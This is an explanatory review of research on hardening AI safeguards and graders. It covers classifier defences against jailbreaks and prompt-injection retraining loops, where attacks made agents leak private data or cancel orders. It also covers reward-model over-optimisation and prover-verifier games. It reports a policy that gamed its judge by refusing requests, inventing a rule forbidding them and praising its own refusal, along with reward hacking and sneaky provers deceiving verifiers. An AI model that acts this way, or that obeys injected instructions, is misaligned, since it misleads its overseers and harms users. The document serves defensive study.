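Anthropic points out that participants had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could retrain them and watch for suspicious users. On the other hand, a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to report a success. A corrected version of the grader would have changed only 0.26% of its decisions.

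In May 2025, Anthropic moved its bounty programme to the classifiers guarding Claude Opus 4. It pays for universal jailbreaks of its deployed systems through HackerOne. Anthropic says that, besides filtering in real time, it runs stronger classifiers afterwards to look for jailbreaks, and that some users have access without the real-time filter.

### Why the filter needed to see the whole conversation

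Further tests exposed a problem that more training data could not easily fix. One classifier read the prompt and another read the answer, but neither saw both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or had Claude answer in disguised terms that make sense only alongside the prompt. The classifier that read the answer could not learn what those terms meant because it never saw the prompt.

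Such tricks also make the chatbot less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces capability even less.

They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then follows the answer with the prompt still in its context. They used their existing input classifier for this, without special training. It was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read the answers.

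To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious, about 10% of traffic. Many false alarms are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything itself. If the small classifier costs a third as much as the large one, the cost per exchange is $\tfrac13 + 0.1 \approx 0.43$ of the large classifier's, and the small one accounts for 77% of the total. Together with newer models and faster software, this arrangement cut the cost to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's.

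The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, which multiplies Claude's activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. On Gemma 3 27B, an open model, a probe on every layer would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

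Training the probe raises the same difficulty as training the output classifier, because a harmful and a harmless conversation may begin with the same harmless sentences. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give those sentences a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger it, and then weighted the loss at position $t$ by

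$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}},$$

where $z_t$ is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability. Three positions with scores of −2, 0 and 3 get weights of less than 1%, about 5% and about 95%. The probe can therefore call the opening of a harmful conversation harmless at almost no cost, but pays heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless one.

The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. But its errors overlapped less with theirs, and combining the probe with one classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the system uses a weighted sum of their scores to make the decision.

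### What the new filter cost and what got past it

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems by offering people up to $25,000 or $35,000 for universal jailbreaks. They call a jailbreak high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost relative to the old system | High-risk jailbreaks found | Jailbreaks per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
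|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the final system uses less computing is strong, and Anthropic estimates that it uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The evidence for better robustness is weaker because the counts of high-risk jailbreaks are so small. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none would still occur about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also used different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the prizes and half the questions along the way.

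Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one in the two-classifier system during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme may end without a winner only because the prize was too small or too few people took part.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that figure is the 0.38-point increase in refusals reported in the 2025 paper, which used different rules and a different sample. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old system refused 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the filter flagged during a month when it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its scores,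 so some of those flags may have been correct.

### Continuous attack and retraining against prompt injection

Google and OpenAI have described similar loops for defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page. In these loops, the model under attack itself learns to ignore the instructions.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report on Google DeepMind's loop. Automated attackers tried to make Gemini, Google's chatbot, send a user's private data to a stranger. The developers collected the attacks that worked. They then produced a safe response to each one by adding a warning to the prompt, and trained the next model to respond that way without the warning. The training data included an email tool but not a calendar tool. The table gives attack success rates before and after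 for passport numbers:

| New attacks against each model | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model exploring many rewordings | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Language model revising after criticism | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens added to the injected text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, but an attacker would choose the best method, which still succeeded 94.6% of the time against the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues had first replayed old attacks, whose success rate fell from 92% to 18%, and they say that stopping there would have misled them. Adding a warning to the prompt as well reduced the 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had already limited attacks on Gemini 2.0 to a 10.8% success rate, so it probably accounts for most of the reduction.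 It also tells the model not to reveal private information, which is inconvenient for users who want to share theirs.

OpenAI runs the loop on its Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on a user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker tries each injection on a simulated agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked, and has released a retrained version to all Atlas users. It reports no attack success rates from before or after the retraining, and says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

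*GPT-Red* is OpenAI's later and much larger system. Its attacker was allowed to change a single tool result or a few unimportant files, as someone who controls one web page might. In a copy of an earlier public competition, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. It also tested messages on a simulation of an office vending machine run by an AI agent, then used what it had learned to make the real machine cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

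OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of these attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of task it had not trained on. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test, though labelling errors may have lowered these scores. When the attacker searched the competition scenarios again for new attacks on GPT-5.6, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. On direct injections, which a user types into the chat, the failure rate was 0.05%. Because failure rates differ by a factor of up to a thousand between tests, a single "robustness" number for the model would mean little.

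### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can verify a working jailbreak if they can reproduce it, but they have to take most of the other evidence on trust. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their system to keep it secure, and only Anthropic can see the traffic behind its refusal rates. OpenAI keeps its attacker private because others could use it to do harm, so nobody else can rerun the attacks. On its page about *GPT-Red*, OpenAI says that tests for needless refusals showed no harm to normal use, but it gives no figures.

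The companies also choose the attackers, the questions and the grader. When the attacker comes from the same laboratory and has supplied the training data, a low success rate may reflect how well the defender knows that attacker. Anthropic's public challenge is more convincing because outsiders chose their own methods and the company published the result when they succeeded. British and American government institutes have also attacked versions of the newer filter, but Cunningham and colleagues give no separate results for them.

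## How is a grader hardened against a model that tries to fool it?

Training a policy on a grader's scores amounts to an attack on the grader, even if nothing in the policy resembles an intention to cheat. Each training step makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, including bad ones that the grader overrates. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

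Developers can apply the same loop they use for filters. Labeling is again the hard part, because a person or an automated check has to identify which high-scoring answers are bad.

### How over-optimisation develops

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation without having people judge the answers. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

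They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy itself changes. In both cases the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original policy, using the KL divergence, which is the average log of how much more likely the new answers have become. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score follows

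$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they turn into losses. Both depend on the proxy and on the method. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1, at $d = 2$, which means choosing among about 150 answers. At $d = 4$, or about 24 million answers, the gold score falls back to 0, so the chosen answer is no better than a random one. The proxy's score rises throughout, so a developer who sees only that score would not notice the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

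Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could be optimised further before quality fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work gave no explicit law for the amount of data. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

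Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn that length is good, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped being true. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality. Then an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1.6 points better than average in true quality, because $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$. A higher score still means a better answer on average, though the gain is smaller than the score suggests.

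This is a reason to keep retraining the grader on the policy's new answers. If the developers replace the proxy $k$ times at equal intervals, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, each stage covers a distance $d/k$. Adding up the $k$ stages gives

$$R_{\text{RL}} = k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Retraining over $k$ stages therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further retraining adds less than the last. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining and found that over-optimisation tends to shrink from one iteration to the next, while the gains in performance diminish.

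### Judges that reason before they score

Language model judges might be harder to fool if they write out their reasoning before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using Gao and colleagues' design. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to agree with it, used those judges to train three policies, and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

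Policies trained with judges that gave a score straight away were all badly over-optimised by the end of training. Most earned the top score from their own judge, while the gold judge's score fell. With 14-billion-parameter judges, the gold judge's score peaked higher and fell later than with smaller judges, but it still fell. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall either.

Some of the reasoning judges gave the opposite result, and their agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict which ones would.

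| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge (100 = perfect) | Gold judge's score late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Falling |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rising |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falling |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Falling |
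| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rising |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Falling |

The policy that started from Llama 3.1 had learned to raise its scores by refusing the user's request, inventing a rule that forbade it, and adding a favourable review of its own refusal. The researchers discovered this only when they read the answers, and it was consistent across the 100 or so they inspected. The gold judge kept rewarding these refusals even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to rule them out.

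The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative writing questions of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of a standard baseline model 89.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model, scored 85.2%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%, and the other two policies did not reach the same level.

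The small judges had probably learned the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that exploited a small judge also exploited the gold judge. Only the judges that copied the gold judge's reasoning had this effect. Gao and colleagues treated the gold model as the truth by definition, so exploiting a shared blind spot would count as real improvement in their experiment. They left the case where the policy actively manipulates its grader to later work because they thought their models were too weak for it. An 8-billion-parameter policy that writes its own review comes close to that case.

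### Adv-RM

Developers can use reinforcement learning to find a grader's flaws before they use the grader to train a model. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* with a method called Adv-RM. They trained an adversarial policy to write bad answers that a target reward model, $R_1$, scores highly. Since no person reads the answers during the search, they used a second reward model, $R_2$, to estimate which ones were bad.

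Their first idea was to reward the adversary for answers on which the two models disagree. But the models may both like an answer and disagree only on how much. The researchers therefore gave $R_2$ a larger weight, $\lambda$, and added a condition:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x)\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to prompt $x$. The constant $C$ is large enough that the lower line is always worse than the upper one. The researchers rescaled both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. The table uses invented scores, with $\lambda = 10$, $T = 0$ and $C = 25$.

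| Answer | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Gap between the models | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and $R_1$ likes it more | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Bad, and only $R_1$ is fooled | 0.5 | −2.0 | 2.5 | +20.5 |
| Bad, and neither is fooled | −0.3 | −3.0 | 2.7 | −25.3 |
| Bad, and both are fooled | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | −18.0 |

Unlike the gap alone, the weighted reward separates the first two answers. In tests against a gold model, the full method succeeded in 92.9% of cases, where success meant an answer that the target scored above average and the gold model scored in roughly its bottom 5%. With equal weights, success dropped to 16.4%. Without the condition on $R_1$, it dropped to zero, presumably because the adversary could earn a high reward by writing answers that both models scored very low.

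The loop then runs as follows:

1. Train the adversary against the current reward model and save the answers it writes along the way.
2. Keep an answer only if $R_1$ scores it above $T(x)$ and its value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that $R_1$ scores above average. Label the ordinary answer as preferred and the adversary's as rejected.
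4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original human preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new model. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked.

People don't label anything in these steps, so the method depends on the adversary's answers actually being worse. To check this, the researchers attacked three leading public reward models and asked four people to compare the answers, 50 pairs for each method. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversary's answer higher and the human judge preferred the other one.

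| Reward model attacked | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Best simpler attack, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

For two of the three models, roughly one pair in five would have gone into the training data with a wrong or doubtful label. That is much less noise than in the paraphrases from Redwood's injury project, but it is still a lot. Llama 405B disagreed sharply with the human raters about the 70-billion-parameter model. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that such judges are sometimes fooled by the same answers.

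Each reward model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest to text without punctuation. Answers that fooled one model rarely fooled the others.

### What retraining with Adv-RM achieved

The researchers tested the full loop, including retraining, on reward models with 8 billion parameters rather than on those three public models. They then used these reward models to train policies of the same size. With the retrained reward model, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one, but its peak quality was only slightly higher. Retraining therefore mostly helps developers who can't tell exactly when to stop training the policy, by giving them more room for error.

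Training with two adversarial rounds took 672 hours of GPU time, compared with 224 hours for ordinary training, which uses 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round adds 192 hours for the adversary and 32 for a new reward model.

Policies did best when the reward model had trained on about 1,000 adversarial pairs and did worse when it had trained on more. Bukharin and colleagues think this is because the adversary's answers are too much alike, so the reward model overfits to them. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning against chatbots show the same lack of variety. A third round of adversarial training brought hardly any further gain.

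RRM, which takes much less compute, was a strong competitor to Adv-RM. It needs no adversary and trains the reward model to reject real answers written for a different question. Policies trained with Adv-RM were still considerably more stable, and a developer could use both methods.

### Flaws that both reward models share

Adv-RM can't find a flaw that $R_1$ and $R_2$ share. In the last row of the table of invented scores, a bad answer fools both models, and the adversary loses 18 points for writing it. This penalty steers the search away from such answers. A policy later trained on $R_1$ gets no such penalty and may well find them.

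The choice of second reward model therefore matters a great deal. In the experiments with a gold model, $R_1$ and $R_2$ started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data in a different order, so any mistake that came from the pretrained model or the data was probably in both. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found this weakness in a related defence, which scores each answer with a group of reward models and combines their scores. Such groups reduced reward hacking, but several real hacks still worked because every member scored them too highly. The paper also compared groups whose members were pretrained separately with groups that differed only in later training, since members of the latter share any errors they inherited from pretraining.

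Disagreement between graders is also a weak sign of quality for ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues compared the value $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ with the gold score and found a correlation of −0.05 for answers from an ordinary chatbot and −0.70 for answers from the adversary. When two graders disagree strongly, the answer is probably bad, but small disagreements are noise. Penalising every disagreement while training the policy therefore mostly adds noise to the reward.

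Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train an additional model, the auditor, to detect answers that exploit it. A policy called the hacker looks for flaws in the reward model, while the auditor learns to recognise the hacker's answers from the reward model's internal activations. In the real training, the auditor lowers the reward for suspicious answers. An auditor trained on one kind of task also helped with others. Cheating carried over between tasks too, as a hacker trained only to cheat on programming tasks became more prone to flattery.

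### Training on edited answers

Developers can avoid the labelling problem if they know that a change can't make an answer better. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used this idea. Swapping letters, replacing words to raise the score, or inserting an unrelated sentence should never improve an answer. For an original answer $y$ and an edited version $y'$, they added a penalty to the training loss of the reward model $R$:

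$$w\,\max\big(0,\; R(x,y') - R(x,y)\big)^2$$

If the edited answer scores 1.5 and the original scores 1.0, the penalty is $0.25\,w$. If the edited answer scores lower, there is no penalty. Tamber and colleagues combined this penalty with small shifts to the embeddings and trained reward models with 3 billion parameters. They then attacked the models with a search of up to 512 steps that edits a bad answer until it scores higher than a good one.

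| Attack | Success, ordinary reward model | Success after combined training | Average steps needed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 → 276 |
| Token replacements chosen with the gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 → 272 |
| Plausible words suggested by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 → 83 |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer | 2.3% | 0.03% | — |

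In the last row, success means only that the inserted sentence raised the score. The attack that still works best after training needs no access to the reward model's weights. Training on one kind of edit did not reliably protect against others, and shifting the embeddings did little against inserted sentences.

The researchers also trained policies with the hardened reward models, this time with 8 billion parameters. These policies drifted less from their starting point than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, and a language model judge slightly preferred them. At one setting, the policy trained with the hardened model won 46.3% of the comparisons, lost 42.6% and tied the rest. Because a policy can also learn to fool judges, this small preference is weak evidence that hardening helped, though the smaller drift also supports that conclusion.

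### Provers and verifiers

In mathematics and programming, a program can often label a final answer right or wrong by checking it. It is harder to recognise a bad argument for a wrong answer when no such check is available. Researchers have approached this problem through interactive proofs, an idea from the theory of computation in which a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, it is easier to confirm that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 than to find those factors.

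Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this into a way of training neural networks. The verifier earns reward for giving the right answer to a yes-or-no question. The prover earns reward whenever the verifier says "yes", right or wrong. A good verifier needs two properties:

- Completeness: if the right answer is "yes", some prover can convince the verifier of it.
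- Soundness: if the right answer is "no", no prover can get the verifier to say "yes".

A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless, and one that accepts everything is complete but just as useless.

Anil and colleagues showed that the order of play matters. If the prover commits to its strategy first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first, without knowing which question will come up, the prover can exploit any weakness, so the verifier does best with a rule that can't be fooled. The researchers proved that every equilibrium of this version has both properties. If the two commit at the same time, one equilibrium still has a good verifier, but another has a verifier that ignores the prover.

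The researchers tested the idea on images of 10 by 10 squares, each containing a red or a blue plus sign. The verifier could look at only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where. It could have reached high accuracy in training by spotting a giveaway in the prover's messages instead of checking the image, so the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier trained in the game was right every time it said "yes". A verifier trained only with an honest prover was wrong every time it said "yes", because the prover had learned to make it say "yes" to the wrong images.

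### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, moved the game to language models and school mathematics problems with known answers. They used one language model as the prover and told it in the prompt to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and the sneaky prover a convincing solution with a wrong answer. The verifier was a much smaller language model. Training went through several rounds:

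1. Divide the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for the prover.
2. Train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training solutions come from the untrained prover and the provers of all earlier rounds in equal parts, with as many correct as incorrect ones from each.
3. Train the prover by reinforcement learning in both roles against this verifier.
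4. Add the new prover's solutions to the mixture and start again, with the verifier and the prover both reset to their original weights.

Only the training mixture changes from round to round. It always includes solutions from earlier provers, so each new verifier is still trained against old tricks. Because the verifier is reset each round, any improvement in a later one must come from the data. A program compares each final answer with the known one, so the labels are reliable however persuasive the solution is. Bukharin and colleagues point out that this also limits the method to tasks where such a check exists. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, generalised the game to several protocols, some with more than one prover, and tested them on checking computer code.

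Kirchner and colleagues then attacked the verifiers from each round with new provers that had only the sneaky role. They counted an attack as successful when 95% of the prover's answers were wrong and the verifier scored them as highly as the helpful prover's correct solutions. Provers generally needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. The flaws in the sneaky solutions also became harder to see, going from several obvious errors in early solutions to a single wrong step in later, mostly sound ones.

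Another version of the game had no roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, as in ordinary training with a reward model. The prover took longer to over-optimise in later rounds, so plain retraining helps too. But those verifiers did not always become more robust against sneaky provers.

### When the verifier can recognise the role

The choice of reward for the prover turned out to be important. Kirchner and colleagues compared two. Let $V$ be the verifier's score for a solution and $V'$ the same score minus the average for that batch. A solution fits the role if it is correct and the prover was told to be helpful, or incorrect and the prover was told to be sneaky. For a convincing solution with a score of 1.2 and an unconvincing one with −0.5, in a batch that averages 0, the rewards are:

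| Solution | Reward that puts persuasion first | Reward that puts the role first |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the role, convincing | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Fits the role, unconvincing | −1 | −0.5 |
| Doesn't fit the role, convincing | −1.2 | −2 |
| Doesn't fit the role, unconvincing | −1 | −2 |

The reward in the right-hand column immediately rewards a sneaky prover for a wrong answer, even if its solution is unconvincing. The prover's accuracy fell quickly, but its solutions became convincing only slowly. The number of steps a sneaky prover needed did not rise consistently over the rounds, so the verifier was not steadily improving.

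Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the prover's helpful and sneaky roles drifted into different writing styles. Nearly all helpful solutions are correct and nearly all sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier that recognises the style can score well in training without checking any mathematics. Recognising that style would not help it against a sneaky prover with a new one. A grader trained only to tell human answers from generated ones has the same problem.

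To test the explanation, the researchers trained a very small model to guess the role from the solution. They measured the chance that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, where 0.5 means guessing. With the reward that puts persuasion first, this chance was close to 1 at the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the other reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the researchers had tuned their settings mainly for the reward that worked.

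### How large should the verifier be?

A larger verifier is harder to fool in most of the experiments on over-optimisation, so a developer might want one as large as possible. In the prover-verifier game that was wrong. Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, measured by the computing used to pretrain it:

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and the prover wrote degenerate, repetitive solutions |
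| 1/1,000 | Some attacks still succeeded until the fourth round of retraining |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first verifier had been replaced |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were hard to read |

A verifier that is too small may be unable to follow the mathematics, in which case retraining won't help. According to Kirchner and colleagues, a prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier its own size because the two are so similar. They can't rule out that better settings would have made both sizes work. They also tried only three kinds of attack, and a prover with more than 8,000 steps might have beaten the verifier at 1/100.

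*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested existing commercial models without training them for the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued for wrong answers to hard science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had up to 12 rounds of discussion to decide whether to accept them. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%), and 18 (9.1%) when the researchers told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. The difference could easily be due to chance. Both rates are low, but Sonnet was only following instructions. A prover trained against the verifier for thousands of steps would probably do better, as Kirchner's sneaky provers did.

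### The legibility tax

The game also affects how easily people can read the prover's solutions. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging correctness. With the helpful prover from the game, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and many more of them were correct.

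The evidence for this is fairly good, based on nearly 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors. The claim that people also found later sneaky solutions harder to catch rests on a small pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could explain that result.

The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax and suggest that it might disappear if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution so that a verifier could check it.

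In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work as a solution that was easy to check, and lost reward if it changed the final answer. A sneaky translator was given the correct answer so that it could avoid it, and tried to convince the verifier of a wrong one. The verifier learned to tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones.

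| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy disappeared. The design almost guarantees this, since the translator never has to solve anything. It is less certain that the solutions became easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the solutions became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They also used small models and only two rounds.

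The ordinary game lost far more accuracy in Kim and Lee's experiments than in those of Kirchner and colleagues, so the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee say one cause of the larger loss could be that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. A prover that reasoned in private first might recover much of the lost accuracy without a separate translator.

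## Can a grader and the model it grades be trained together?

In most methods for hardening a grader, developers attack the grader, retrain it, and then train a policy on its scores. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains both models at once, so the grader can adapt as soon as the policy finds a weakness. Researchers tried this on text for years with poor results, because the discriminator, which is the GAN's grader, gives a text generator a much weaker training signal than it gives an image generator. Since 2025, large pretrained models have made the approach work on some tasks. It can produce a better policy, but the final grader usually makes a poor filter.

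### Why GANs transferred badly to text

An image generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output, which shows how to adjust each pixel of a fake image to make it look more real. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *SeqGAN* why this fails for text. The generator can't shift a word slightly, because the vocabulary probably has no word at the shifted position. The discriminator also scores only finished texts, so the score doesn't show which word lowered it.

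They got around both problems by treating the generator as a policy and training it with reinforcement learning. The reward for a finished text is $D(Y)$, the discriminator's probability that the text is real. To value a word in the middle of a text, the program finishes the text $N$ times from that point and averages the scores:

$$Q(Y_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(Y^{(n)}_{1:T}\big)$$

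Here $Y_{1:t}$ is the text up to word $t$ and $Y^{(n)}_{1:T}$ is one of its completions. If three completions score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, word $t$ gets a reward of 0.4. Training then raises the probability of words with higher rewards. Yu and colleagues first trained the generator to predict the next word of real texts, then alternated between updating it and retraining the discriminator on the generator's newest output.

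This signal is noisy. An image generator gets a gradient for every pixel value, but a text generator only learns how well the words it sampled did, not how the thousands of other possible words would have done. *MaskGAN* (Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai, 2018) reduced the noise in two ways. It gave the generator real texts with words missing, so that the discriminator could score each filled-in word separately. It also trained a third network, the critic, to predict the reward, and subtracted that prediction from the actual reward. If a typical text gets a reward of 0.6, a text that gets 0.55 should become less likely, but without the subtraction its positive reward makes it more likely. The critic cut the variance of the gradient by about a factor of ten.

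When raters compared film reviews written by MaskGAN with reviews by the same model trained without a discriminator, they preferred MaskGAN's 44.3% of the time and the other model's 18.3%, with no preference in the remaining cases. But MaskGAN's samples were more repetitive, with 88.2% of their four-word sequences unique, compared with 92.6% for the other model. With badly chosen settings, MaskGAN wrote grammatical but very repetitive reviews.

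### Text GANs against plain language models

This loss of variety may explain much of the apparent gain in quality. A language model has a setting called temperature, which divides the model's scores for the possible next words before they become probabilities. Suppose three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, they have about 78%, 20% and 2%. The model makes fewer odd choices, so its sentences become better but more alike. Lowering the temperature has this effect on an ordinary model without any further training.

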